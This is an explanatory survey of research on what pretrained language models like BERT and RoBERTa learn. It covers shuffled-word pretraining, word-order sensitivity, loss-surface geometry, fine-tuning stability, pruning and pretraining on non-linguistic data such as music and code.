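A shuffled sentence still shows which words appear together. If a model has to fill the gap in "can when cooked ___ it's your you supper", "cooked" and "supper" make "eat" a good guess whatever their position. By making such guesses over millions of sentences, the model learns that "eat" tends to appear with words about food, and "bank" with words about either money or rivers. This reflects what linguists call the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words appearing alongside similar words have similar meanings.

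Many benchmark items require little more. In the MNLI example about the St. Louis Cardinals, anyone who knows that "losing" and "won" are opposites can guess "contradiction" without parsing either sentence.

The controls support this explanation. MNLI accuracy was 82.6% when words stayed within their own sentence, 77.6% when they mixed with words from neighbouring sentences and 71.9% when they had no connection to one another. In their first preprint, Sinha and colleagues attributed the success of gap-filling models "almost entirely" to co-occurrence statistics. They changed this to "mostly" in the published version, although the main figures were the same. The weaker wording is better because keeping runs of words intact helped on nearly every task.

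Co-occurrence can't explain the PAWS result, because the two sentences in a pair contain nearly the same words. The shuffled model seems to have learned about order from the labelled examples. When the researchers scrambled the fine-tuning examples too, its score on normal PAWS items fell from 89.7 to 73.3. The normally pre-trained model's score fell further, from 94.5 to 72.0, so it too depended on seeing ordered examples. Consistent with this, Tu and colleagues' large RoBERTa failed on a similar set after fine-tuning on ordinary question pairs. The models may also get some of their PAWS score by using the distance between the swapped words as a cue.

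Performance on MNLI depended much less on word order. One model was pre-trained and fine-tuned on shuffled text, then tested on shuffled items. It scored 79.8, six points below a normally trained model tested on items in normal order.

A trained probe recovered 87.0 percent of the links in sentence trees from the normal model's vectors and 79.4 percent from the shuffled model's. It also recovered 80.1 percent from a model trained on words drawn by frequency, a text with no grammar to learn, so much of the probe's accuracy must have come from the probe itself. In a more direct test, the models had to choose between the singular and plural form of a verb, with a distracting noun between it and its subject. The normal model was right 91 percent of the time and the shuffled one 59 percent, where guessing gives 50. Shuffling had badly damaged the model's grammar, but most of its GLUE scores barely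 fell.

### Traces of order in shuffled text

Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter*, examined the same models and found that the shuffled text had kept more order than intended. RoBERTa splits rarer words into pieces, so "bootstrapping" might become "boot", "stra" and "pping". Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before splitting them, so the pieces of each word stayed side by side and in the right order. A model can learn from these pieces that neighbouring positions belong together. Short sentences also keep some of their original word pairs by chance.

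Shuffling after the split removed most of this signal. Some words, such as "thank" in "thank you", are typical of short sentences, which leaves a weak statistical link between certain words and certain positions. Abdou and colleagues found that the pattern in a small model's position vectors disappeared when they trained it on words shuffled across the whole corpus, but returned when they gave short and long sentences different vocabularies.

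They also trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's vectors which of two words came first in a sentence. It was right 80 percent of the time for the normal model, 72 percent for the shuffled one and 50 percent, or chance, for the model without position vectors. They took this as evidence that shuffled models contain information about natural word order. But the test sentences were in their normal order, so a model could do well just because its vectors retained the positions it was given.

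That ability still matters. When Abdou and colleagues added position vectors to the model that lacked them, just before fine-tuning, its scores improved only on MNLI, where random noise helped too. Apparently a model has to learn to use positions during pre-training, and shuffled text is good enough for that. This would explain why the shuffled model did so much better than the one without positions. The model without positions is also a harsher control than it looks, because on a task with two sentences it can't distinguish the words of one from the words of the other.

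Their most important evidence comes from tasks outside GLUE. They fine-tuned the same models on SuperGLUE and on the pronoun problems of WinoGrande:

| Task | Normal | Shuffled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC: judge answers to questions about a paragraph | 67.8 | 66.2 | 1.6 |
| COPA: choose the likelier cause or effect | 61.6 | 59.7 | 1.9 |
| WiC: does a word have the same sense twice? | 67.4 | 63.0 | 4.4 |
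| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 77.6 | 72.4 | 5.2 |
| WinoGrande: what does a pronoun refer to? | 62.9 | 55.7 | 7.2 |
| CB: is the writer committed to a claim? | 88.2 | 79.7 | 8.5 |
| WSC: what does a pronoun refer to? | 73.5 | 62.9 | 10.6 |
| ReCoRD: fill in a name missing from a news summary | 73.5 | 61.1 | 12.4 |

Abdou and colleagues report an average gap of 8.1 points on the last six tasks, compared with 1.75 on the first two and 3.3 on GLUE. They attribute the larger gap to the six tasks needing more context-sensitive inferences. But they grouped the tasks by the size of their gaps, so part of the contrast was bound to appear. The average over all eight tasks is about 6.5 points, still about twice the GLUE average.

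The contrast is larger when scores are compared with chance. WinoGrande offers two options, so the normal model's score of 62.9 is only 12.9 points above chance, and shuffling removed more than half of that margin. On MNLI, shuffling removed about one fifteenth of the margin. Word order matters in pronoun items such as "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him" because a reader has to know that Sid did the explaining, and both names fit the other words equally well. WinoGrande and ReCoRD had also been filtered to remove items solvable from simple cues, which probably forced the models to use order.

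The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. A model with poor grammar can come within a few points of a normal one on GLUE, so a good GLUE score is weak evidence that pre-training taught a model grammar. Training on ordered text helps considerably more on tasks with fewer shortcuts. Neither result shows that an ordinary RoBERTa ignores word order. Models trained on shuffled text can reach most of its GLUE score without learning normal word order, but this doesn't establish how RoBERTa reaches its own score.

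### When order is redundant

Whether scrambling matters depends on how much the words themselves reveal about their original order. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, trained a model to restore scrambled Wikipedia sentences and then tested it on simple new ones. For sentences like "Sam throws the rock", it recovered the original order 94.8 percent of the time, because only one of the nouns could plausibly be the subject. For sentences like "Sam beats John", it managed 50.6 percent, about what it would get by guessing who beat whom. Most sentences may be closer to the first kind, a pattern that *Grammatical cues to subjecthood are redundant in a majority of simple clauses* (2022) reports across languages.

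Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy then checked whether RoBERTa kept its answer when they scrambled a test item. It usually did when the order was easy to recover, although the interval for the estimated effect just included zero. RoBERTa almost always gave the same answer on film reviews, but on BoolQ and COPA it changed its answers much more often as the order became harder to recover. COPA's gap in the table above is small despite this sensitivity, but the normal model there scored only 61.6 on a two-way choice, so its score had little room to fall before reaching chance.

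Models also learn some kinds of word better than others from co-occurrence. Zhu, McCoy and Frank trained small RoBERTa and GPT-2 models on about three million sentences of speech to children. In one version of the text, they shuffled the words. In another, they kept the sentence structure but replaced the words around each verb with random ones of the same type, so that "eat your supper" might become "eat your one". The models learned verbs better from the text with replaced words, and nouns better from the shuffled text. This makes sense for a verb like "see" in "Let's see if Granny's home", whose meaning is clearer from the clause that follows than from the nouns nearby.

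### Word order in newer models

The nearest recent equivalent to the shuffled pre-training is *Scaling Makes It Possible*, in which Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models already trained on normal text and trained them further on reordered text. They measured perplexity, a version of the loss in which a value of 3 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. When the text followed a fixed reordering rule, the increase in perplexity over normal text was mostly smaller for larger models. With part of each sentence reversed, for example, perplexity was 5.5 percent higher for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 2.9 percent higher for the largest. With random shuffling, the increase was greater for the largest model (39.3 percent) than for the smallest (33.6 percent).

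Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models depend less on grammar and more on meaning. A simpler reading is that larger models are better at learning rules, including strange ones, and that a random shuffle has no rule to learn. Larger models may even get more out of normal word order, since their perplexity improved by 9 percent on normal text but only 5 percent on shuffled text.

Sentence structure also affects how models represent text internally. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, measured how much 16 models, from BERT-style networks to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, agree on which sentences are similar. Agreement fell when the researchers replaced sentences with unstructured lists of words. So the models' representations do reflect structure, though the models may not use it to work out who did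 what. Changing the roles in an event lowered agreement much less than changing logical scope, meaning what words such as "not" apply to. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared "The lawyer saved the author" with its passive, which means the same, and with a version that swaps the two people. In BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, the similarity between internal representations followed the sentences' form rather than the roles, unlike human judgements. Some attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within a layer, did track the roles reliably.

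Reasoning models can tolerate a surprising amount of scrambling in their written reasoning. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) had three models solve problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, then shuffled all the words of their reasoning and made the models answer immediately.

| Model | Maths, reasoning intact | Maths, words shuffled | Code, reasoning intact | Code, words shuffled |
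|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0 | 77.7 | 55.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3 | 62.2 | 50.3 | 31.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.7 | 89.7 | 63.5 | 27.2 |

When random words replaced the reasoning, the models solved 0 to 3 percent of the maths problems, so the shuffled text did carry the information. The base version of OLMo did as well on shuffled maths as the post-trained one, which suggests that this tolerance of scrambling comes from pre-training. But the reasoning usually contained the final answer, so the models only had to find it, and masking the digits brought accuracy down to zero. Scrambling did serious harm in programming tasks, which require more than finding a number.

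Restoring a lost order is harder. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 3,543 scrambled four-character fixed expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each with only one accepted order. Answering directly, the models restored 12 to 31 percent correctly, while choosing at random among the other 23 possible orders would give about 4 percent. None of the twelve is among the strongest models of late 2026, and the task depends on remembering set phrases as much as on grammar. Having to answer immediately also made the task harder, since DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 20 to 62 percent when it could write a line of reasoning first.

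## How pre-training makes fine-tuning easier

Besides co-occurrence, there is another possible reason why shuffled pre-training lowered scores so little. Pre-training sets hundreds of millions of weights before fine-tuning begins, and fine-tuning works better from some settings than from others. A pre-trained model may score higher partly because its weights are a good starting point, whatever they encode about English. Researchers who cut parts out of BERT raised this possibility, as the next section describes. Much of the evidence for it comes from the geometry of training.

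### Drawing a loss surface

Let θ stand for the full list of a model's weights. For the large BERT, that is 345 million numbers, which fix one point in a space of 345 million dimensions. Every point has a loss, J(θ), much as every point on a map has a height, and training moves the weights downhill. Nobody can draw such a surface, so researchers draw a two-dimensional slice of it:

f(α, β) = J(θ<sub>0</sub> + αδ<sub>1</sub> + βδ<sub>2</sub>).

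θ<sub>0</sub> and θ<sub>1</sub> are the weights before and after training on the task. δ<sub>1</sub> = θ<sub>1</sub> − θ<sub>0</sub> is the direction from the first to the second, δ<sub>2</sub> is another direction, and α and β set how far to move along each. So f(0, 0) is the loss at the start of training, f(1, 0) is the loss at the end, and f(α, 0) for α between 0 and 1 gives the loss along the straight line from θ<sub>0</sub> to θ<sub>1</sub>.

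Hao, Dong and colleagues (2019) used such slices in *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT* to study why fine-tuning BERT works so well. For δ<sub>2</sub> they took the change in weights from fine-tuning on a different dataset, rescaled to the same length as δ<sub>1</sub>. They calculated the loss at 40 values of α and 40 of β, each between −4 and 4, for 1,600 points per picture. A slice covers only two of 345 million directions, so a smooth picture doesn't rule out steep rises in loss elsewhere.

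### BERT against the same network untrained

Hao and colleagues compared the large BERT with a network of the same architecture that started from random weights. They trained both on four GLUE tasks: MNLI, the film reviews of SST-2, the small entailment set RTE and the paraphrase set MRPC. BERT made three to five passes through the training examples. The randomly initialized network needed eight passes on SST-2 and 16 on the other tasks.

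Even with the extra passes, the untrained network's loss fell more slowly and tended to end higher. On RTE it hardly changed during the first few passes. The slices of the loss surface suggest why. From BERT's weights, the loss fell fairly steadily along the path to the end point, and the first pass already moved the weights roughly in the final direction. From random weights, the first few passes moved them in other directions, the surface was rougher, and on MRPC the path crossed a region of higher loss. BERT also ended in a much wider low-loss region, where small changes to the weights raised the loss very little.

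A network this large could easily memorise a few thousand examples and then do badly on new ones, which is called overfitting. To check for this, Hao and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MRPC for the usual five passes and then for 20 more. Its error on new examples stayed about the same, and its weights stayed in the same basin.

The plotted widths may not be directly comparable, because one unit of α is the whole distance between the starting and final weights. If fine-tuning moves the weights less than training from scratch does, the same width represents a shorter distance for fine-tuning. Hao and colleagues normalised the scales in a set of one-dimensional curves, and BERT's minima still looked flatter.

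They also tested which layers fine-tuning had changed in ways that mattered. They took the fine-tuned models and reset a third of the layers at a time to their pre-trained values:

| Task | Fine-tuned BERT | Layers 0–7 reset | Layers 8–15 reset | Layers 16–23 reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.5 | 86.7 | 84.7 | 32.9 |
| RTE | 75.5 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 47.3 |
| SST-2 | 94.0 | 93.7 | 93.1 | 59.3 |
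| MRPC | 90.2 | 88.0 | 80.2 | 78.2 |

Resetting the eight layers nearest the input lowered scores by at most 2.2 points, and did not lower the MNLI score at all. Resetting the top eight lowered the MNLI score to chance. Hao and colleagues concluded that the lower layers hold representations of language that transfer from task to task. This is plausible, but the table shows only that the lower layers were already good enough for these tasks. That could be because they encode grammar or which words tend to appear together.

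### Fine-tuning runs that fail

Fine-tuning can fail even when it starts from BERT's weights. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, fine-tuned the large BERT 25 times per task, changing only the random seed between runs. They counted a run as failed if the model did no better than always guessing the most common label. With the recipe from the original BERT paper, the average run on RTE scored 50.9 percent, below the 53 percent it would get by always guessing that label.

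Earlier researchers had blamed small training sets for failed fine-tuning runs. When Mosbach and colleagues cut three tasks to 1,000 examples each, many more runs failed. But when they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as the full dataset would have taken, the failures almost disappeared. The lack of data still lowered accuracy, but the instability came from stopping training too early.

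Catastrophic forgetting, the other suspected cause of the failures, was more likely a symptom. It occurs when a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. The failed models had become worse at filling gaps, and resetting about ten of the 24 layers was often enough to restore the skill. But they hadn't learned the new task either, since their training loss stayed near 0.69, the loss from guessing between two labels.

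Mosbach and colleagues found the problem in the gradient, which measures how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss. Training uses the gradient to adjust the weights, and computes it backwards from the last layer to the first. In a failed run, the gradient was large in the top layers and almost zero in the lower ones, so most of the network stopped learning. By the end of a successful run, it was nearly a hundred times larger than in the failed run.

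A missing correction in Adam, the algorithm that sets the size of each training step, contributed to this. The correction multiplies the size of step *t* by √(1 − 0.999<sup>t</sup>) / (1 − 0.9<sup>t</sup>), which is 0.32 at the first step, 0.15 at the tenth and 0.31 at the hundredth, so the early steps are smaller. The original BERT recipe left it out, which matters on RTE because a run lasts only about 470 steps. Mosbach and colleagues restored the correction and trained for 20 passes over the data instead of three.

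| Task | Always the commonest label | Original recipe: mean ± s.d. | Original recipe: best run | Revised recipe: mean ± s.d. | Revised recipe: best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 53 | 50.9 ± 4.5 | 67.5 | 67.3 ± 2.7 | 71.1 |
| MRPC | 75 | 84.0 ± 3.9 | 91.2 | 90.3 ± 0.8 | 91.7 |
| CoLA | 0 | 45.6 ± 25.6 | 64.6 | 62.1 ± 1.8 | 65.3 |

Comparing the two recipes gives the most direct evidence that a fine-tuned score partly measures how well the fine-tuning went. Both recipes started from the same pre-trained weights, so BERT's knowledge of English was the same at the start. Yet its average score on CoLA, the grammar task, was 16.5 points higher with the new recipe, which is more than the 11-point gap between BERT and T5 on that task. The best runs of the two recipes hardly differed on MRPC and CoLA, so the original recipe could produce a good result on those tasks but often didn't.

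Mosbach and colleagues also drew loss surfaces, with one direction leading to a failed model and the other to a successful one. On RTE, MRPC and CoLA, the failed run sat in a valley with a high loss, and a barrier separated it from the good minimum. Successful runs varied too. Ten of them on RTE reached almost zero training loss but still differed noticeably on new examples.

### Flat and sharp minima

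Hao and colleagues offered the shape of the minimum as a partial explanation of such differences. Suppose a model has a single weight θ and its loss is ½kθ², so the minimum is at zero and *k* measures how steeply the sides curve. Compare a flat minimum with k = 1 and a sharp one with k = 100, and move the weight by 0.1:

- flat: ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.005
- sharp: ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5

The same small move raises the loss a hundred times as much in the sharp minimum as in the flat one. This could matter for new examples because their loss surface differs slightly from that of the training examples. If its minimum lies 0.1 away, the loss barely rises for the model in the flat minimum. Flatness also makes training easier. A gradient step of size η turns θ into (1 − ηk)θ, which moves towards zero only if η is below 2/k. This limit is 2 for the flat minimum and 0.02 for the sharp one.

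Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised a serious objection to this reasoning. They considered networks with rectifiers, units that pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. In such a network, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves every output as it was. Take the smallest possible case, with one input, two weights and a rectifier between them. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give identical outputs for every input. Now let the input be 1 and the correct output 1, with a loss of half the squared error, and add 0.1 to the second weight:

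- (1, 1) becomes (1, 1.1), the output is 1.1, and the loss is ½ × 0.1² = 0.005
- (10, 0.1) becomes (10, 0.2), the output is 2, and the loss is ½ × 1² = 0.5

These are the flat and sharp minima from before, with k = 1 and k = 100 for the second weight, but now they belong to the same model. Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling can make a minimum of such a network arbitrarily sharp without changing what the network does. If flatness is instead measured by the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss is nearly the same, every minimum is infinitely flat, because the region extends through all the rescaled versions.

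Their proof shows that curvature measured in raw weights can't by itself explain why one model does better on new examples than another, but it doesn't show that training produces such lopsided weights. One remedy is to disturb each weight in proportion to its size. If the second weight grows by 10 percent, both versions of the small network output 1.1 and have the same loss.

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested the corrected measure on modern networks, including 50 copies of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI with different seeds. The copies had almost the same MNLI accuracy, but their error rates on HANS items about word overlap ranged from 45 to 95 percent. The rank correlation between sharpness and error, which would be 1 if sharper models always made more errors, never exceeded 0.04. Among image classifiers,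 the flatter ones did consistently worse on images unlike those in training.

So flatness doesn't identify the copies of BERT that handle grammar best, although *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), discussed in a later section, found that grammatical and heuristic copies settle in separate basins. Hao and colleagues' explanation of BERT's accuracy on new examples also relies on flatness, so it is doubtful too. Their finding that BERT trains faster and more steadily than the untrained network doesn't depend on that explanation.

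### Equal prediction, unequal results

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* that two models with the same pre-training loss can perform differently on later tasks, so pre-training must contribute something besides better prediction. Real text is too complex for a clean test, so they generated artificial text, including one dataset from a random grammar that builds sentences as trees. They could calculate the true probability of every missing word, and therefore the lowest loss any model could reach. They trained models until the loss was close to that minimum.

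They then froze the models and trained a probe on top to identify the grammatical category at a given point in a sentence's tree. They compared an ordinary model of 235 million weights with one whose training included an extra objective intended to worsen its later performance. They also compared both with a representation made of the true probabilities, as if a model were a perfect lookup table.

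| Model | Pre-training loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| Training designed to spoil later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Lookup table of true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

The lookup table does worst despite predicting perfectly. This weakens the argument that a good enough predictor must acquire grammar, since a model can predict perfectly without representing sentence structure in a form a simple probe can read. But ordinary training did produce a useful representation, and larger models had better ones even at almost the same loss. Scaling up improved probe accuracy by 2.0 to 6.9 points, depending on the dataset.

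Liu and colleagues found that flatter models did better. They measured flatness by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvature *k* over all weights. On a third task, the ordinary model had a trace of 8.0 and scored 55.7 percent, while the spoiled model had a trace of 19.3 and scored 50.2 percent. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that training drifts towards flatter minima once the loss can fall no further. Even a perfect predictor often gives the actual next word a low probability, so the gradient from each batch of text remains noisy, which pushes the weights along the valley floor towards its flatter parts.

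Liu and colleagues' last result concerns a toy language of matching brackets. One solution tracks the difference between the numbers of opening and closing brackets, and another fits the right answers with random features. Both predict perfectly, but they proved that the flattest solution transfers to the task of counting mismatched brackets. In this case the flat minimum also captures the language's structure, so the geometric and linguistic explanations can both be true.

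The evidence has limits. The trace uses raw weights, so the rescaling objection applies to it, and all the pre-training text was artificial. The probe did not change the models' weights, so its results are about what the representations contain and how easy it is to read, not whether fine-tuning converges quickly.

### Basins in larger models and during pre-training

More recent work looks at the surface around much larger models. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random noise to the weights of post-trained models and ran benchmarks again. Instead of the usual loss, they recorded whether each answer was right or wrong. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy stayed at exactly 84 percent on school mathematics and 76 percent on a general knowledge exam until the noise passed a standard deviation of 0.0015. Programming was more fragile:

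| Noise added to each weight (s.d.) | Programming score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88% |
| 0.0015 | 86% |
| 0.003 | 80% |
| 0.0045 | 54% |
| 0.006 | 0% |

The smallest model, with half a billion weights, showed hardly any basin. The 32-billion-weight model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's. The basin also widened during pre-training in a small GPT-2-style model that Chen and colleagues trained themselves. They argue that fine-tuning should leave a large model's earlier abilities intact as long as the weights stay inside the basin. This protection covers most directions, but a tiny move in the most harmful direction they could find destroyed every ability they tested.

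The basin comes partly from the scoring. The probability of a model's answer can fall gradually, but the answer changes only when another token becomes more likely, so the score stays flat and then drops sharply. When Chen and colleagues scored by probability instead, the surface was smooth. They think scoring doesn't fully explain the basin, because inside it the models often worded their solutions differently and still got the answer right. The noise was also in raw units, so the comparison between model sizes depends partly on how large each model's weights are.

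In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss surface during pre-training, mainly in models with 93 and 170 million weights. The surface was very sharp at first, then flattened quickly. If the step size rose too fast during this period, the loss jumped and then stalled, as the toy example's limit of 2/k predicts. This is why developers begin with small steps and increase them gradually.

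Later, the batch size, meaning the amount of text behind each step, decided the shape. Batches of 0.49 million tokens led to wider basins, and batches of 7.8 million led to deeper ones, which means a lower loss. Zhou and colleagues explain this with a quantity that training tends to make small:

F = L + (τ/2) log det H.

L is the loss at the bottom of the basin, and H is the Hessian, the table of curvatures there. Log det H is larger for sharper basins. The noise level τ is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. Smaller batches therefore mean more noise, which gives sharpness more weight and makes training favour wide basins. The derivation assumes infinitely small steps, but its main prediction held up in experiments. Cutting the step size by a factor of 16, enlarging the batch by a factor of 16, or doing both by a factor of four all reduce τ equally, and they produced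 nearly the same loss curve.

A developer can therefore change the width of the basin without changing the training text, so width is a poor measure of how much a model has learned about English. Zhou and colleagues judged their models by the loss on new text rather than by fine-tuning them, so it is still unclear whether the wider or the deeper basin is the better starting point for fine-tuning.

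More pre-training doesn't always give a better starting point. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that models of several sizes and architectures adapted worse after longer pre-training. Its theory predicts the most damage when the new task is unlike the pre-training text. Chen and colleagues say the paper attributes the problem to longer pre-training making the weights less robust to noise, but their own small model became more robust as it trained. Researchers don't yet know which pre-training settings determine the outcome.

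### Better scores from random changes

The newest form of the starting-point account uses no training steps after pre-training. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to the weights of pre-trained models and counted how often the result scored higher on a task than the original. This almost never happened for small models, but the proportion rose steadily with size across the Qwen2.5 family, from half a billion to 32 billion weights. Most of the successful changes were specialised, so a change that improved one kind of task often harmed another.

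Gan and Isola turned this into a method. In one example, they made 5,000 random changes to a model's weights, kept the 50 versions that scored best on a set of training examples, and chose the answer to each test question by a vote among those 50. On models of up to 8 billion weights, the method mostly matched or beat standard post-training techniques that used the same amount of computation. Some of these comparisons favour the random method, because it combined many answers to each question while the other techniques had only one attempt. Gan and Isola also found that part of the gain came from better formatting of answers.

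Random noise contains no information about English or mathematics. The examples were used only to select the useful changes, so the models must already have been nearly able to do the tasks. A higher score after such a search is weak evidence that the model has learned more since pre-training.

When a search picks the best of many random changes to a model's weights, some of those it picks will have scored well by luck. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a smaller search that tried 300 changes at several noise levels and retested the best 20 on separate questions. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, at least one change still helped in 12 of 18 models, but on average only a fifth of the selected changes did. For the three behaviours with the narrowest useful regions of weights, the search found no helpful changes in any model. Random search seems to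 work where the useful region is wide enough to hit by chance.

### Models that answer from a prompt

When researchers fine-tuned a model separately for each task, a better starting point could raise its score on each one. Faster convergence and a wider basin can't help a prompted model this way, because it doesn't train on the test task.

The advantage may still arise earlier, during post-training. A base model that responds well to further training may become a better assistant, which would affect all of its scores together. Two prompted models can therefore score differently because one developer's post-training worked better, even if their base models know the same amount of English. Testing the base models directly would remove this effect, but they are poor at following a question format, so Chen and colleagues left them out of their study.

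Geometry describes the starting point for both fine-tuned and prompted models, but it doesn't explain what made that starting point good. Gan and Isola found one hint when they trained a tiny network to continue simple curves and then made random changes to its weights. Useful changes were common when the network had trained on many kinds of curve and absent when it hadn't trained at all. Variety in the training data evidently helped, but a language corpus contains many kinds of variety, and grammar is only one of them.

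The RoBERTa that Sinha and colleagues pre-trained on shuffled sentences must have been a good starting point too, since it gained nearly as much on MNLI as the normal model. Its loss surface might look much like BERT's, and a plot of that surface would not show how poorly the model handled verb agreement.

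## Is it linguistic content or a good starting point?

BERT fine-tunes quickly and steadily, perhaps because its weights encode English grammar, or perhaps only because they are easy to train further. Plots of the loss surface can't distinguish between these explanations. Some experiments come closer by removing parts of the network, removing language from the pre-training data, or shuffling the weights.

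### Pruning BERT

If BERT does well on GLUE because certain components hold linguistic knowledge, those components should be enough on their own, and the rest should be of little use. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky tested this in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020). The title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that a large untrained network contains a small subnetwork, the "winning ticket", that could reach the same accuracy if trained alone.

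They worked with the smaller BERT. Each of its 12 layers has 12 attention heads and one feed-forward block, which processes every token's vector separately. They fine-tuned it on the nine GLUE tasks with five random seeds per task, then pruned it in two ways, keeping at least 90 percent of the full model's score. Magnitude pruning deletes the individual weights closest to zero, a tenth of them at a time. Structured pruning removes whole heads and feed-forward blocks. To choose them, Prasanna and colleagues treated each component's output as if it passed through a switch ξ, and estimated the component's importance as

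I = E |∂L/∂ξ|,

the average amount by which a slight turn of the switch changes the loss L. Each round removed the least important tenth of the heads and one block.

They then built three subnetworks of equal size. The "good" one contained the parts that survived pruning, the "random" one was drawn at random from the whole model, and the "bad" one contained the pruned parts plus enough surviving parts to match the others in size. They reset each subnetwork to its pre-trained weights and fine-tuned it again. Because they chose and tested the subnetworks on the same development sets, the "bad" ones were about the least useful parts of BERT for those items.

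Magnitude pruning gave the result that the lottery hypothesis predicts. The good subnetworks mostly matched the full model, the random ones did worse and the bad ones worst. With structured pruning, the good subnetworks mostly finished slightly behind the full model, and the random ones did about as well as the good ones. Even the bad ones were respectable:

| Model | MNLI | CoLA | Average of nine tasks |
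|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest label | 35 | 0 | 42 |
| BiLSTM with GloVe word vectors | 66 | 17 | 66 |
| "Bad" heads and blocks, retrained | 80 | 40 | 67 |
| "Bad" individual weights, retrained | 61 | 24 | 51 |
| Untrained BERT, pruned to the same size as the bad heads and blocks | 63 | 0 | 52 |

The BiLSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions. Here it starts from ready-made word vectors called GloVe. The worst heads and blocks of BERT matched it on average, but did clearly better on MNLI and CoLA and clearly worse on two similarity tasks.

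The label "bad" exaggerates how much these subnetworks differed from the good ones. Most of the good subnetworks kept over half of the model, so a bad one of the same size had to include some of the good parts. For instance, if the good subnetwork keeps 60 percent of BERT, a third of the bad one consists of good parts. Neither method pruned the table that supplies each token's first vector, either.

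### Which heads survive

Prasanna and colleagues also looked at which heads survived. If a head mattered because of the grammar it encoded, it should survive whatever the random seed. Agreement between seeds on which heads survived was only 0.15 to 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most heads had similarly low importance, so it hardly mattered which were removed first. Related tasks didn't share more surviving heads either. The two paraphrase tasks, MRPC and QQP, shared fewer than MRPC and MNLI did.

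A small group of heads survived with all five seeds. Together with the feed-forward blocks that always survived, they made up only about 10 to 26 percent of the model's weights on most tasks, and lost about 10 points on average. Prasanna and colleagues trained an image classifier to sort the heads' attention into types, such as attention to neighbouring words, to punctuation and special markers, or evenly to a whole sentence. They counted a pattern as possibly reflecting a grammatical relation only if it was irregular and fitted none of these types. The consistent survivors were no more likely than other heads to show such a pattern, with a correlation of 0.015, or 0.025 after a correction for the size of the input vectors.

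This part of the study rules out the simplest linguistic explanation, in which BERT solves a task with a fixed set of heads that each do an interpretable grammatical job. It doesn't rule out knowledge that many components share. If several heads can find the subject of a verb, different seeds may keep different ones, and a random half of the model will usually include some of them. The Gradient's *When BERT Plays The Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, a plain-language account of the study, raises the possibility that knowledge is "spread across the whole network". It also concedes that the importance scores may be too crude to detect real differences between heads. The scores use the effect of turning a component's switch slightly to estimate the effect of removing the component, which gives only a rough estimate.

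Prasanna and colleagues objected to crediting each new record-holder with "better knowledge of language". They asked whether pre-training succeeds because it leads to the flatter and wider minima that Hao and colleagues had plotted and, if so, whether pre-training on something other than language could produce a similar loss surface. They also thought the bad subnetworks probably did well because GLUE is easy enough for any sufficiently large model to learn. Their own table suggests this isn't the full explanation, because the untrained BERT of the same size averaged 15 points less and scored zero on CoLA. Pre-training had put something useful even into the parts that mattered least, but the scores can't show whether it was grammar.

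### Learning Spanish from piano music

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky had already tested non-linguistic pre-training in *Learning Music Helps You Read* (2020). They trained LSTMs, the one-directional versions of the BiLSTM, to predict the next symbol in several kinds of material, including 172 hours of classical piano in symbolic notation and Java code without its comments. They then froze the networks, trained only new word vectors for Spanish, and measured perplexity on Spanish text. As a control, they used random words drawn with the same frequencies as in Spanish.

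They also made two artificial corpora of paired symbols. In one, the pairs nested like brackets in algebra. In the other, each symbol reappeared some distance later, so the pairs could cross. The last column below gives each material's improvement over random words as a share of Spanish's improvement, measured in loss (the logarithm of perplexity).

| Training material | Perplexity on Spanish | Share of the improvement |
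|---|---|---|
| Random words, Spanish frequencies | 493 | 0% |
| Piano music | 256 | 29% |
| Nested pairs of symbols | 171 | 47% |
| Pairs that may cross | 170 | 47% |
| Java code | 139 | 56% |
| Turkish | 118 | 64% |
| English | 85 | 78% |
| Spanish | 52 | 100% |

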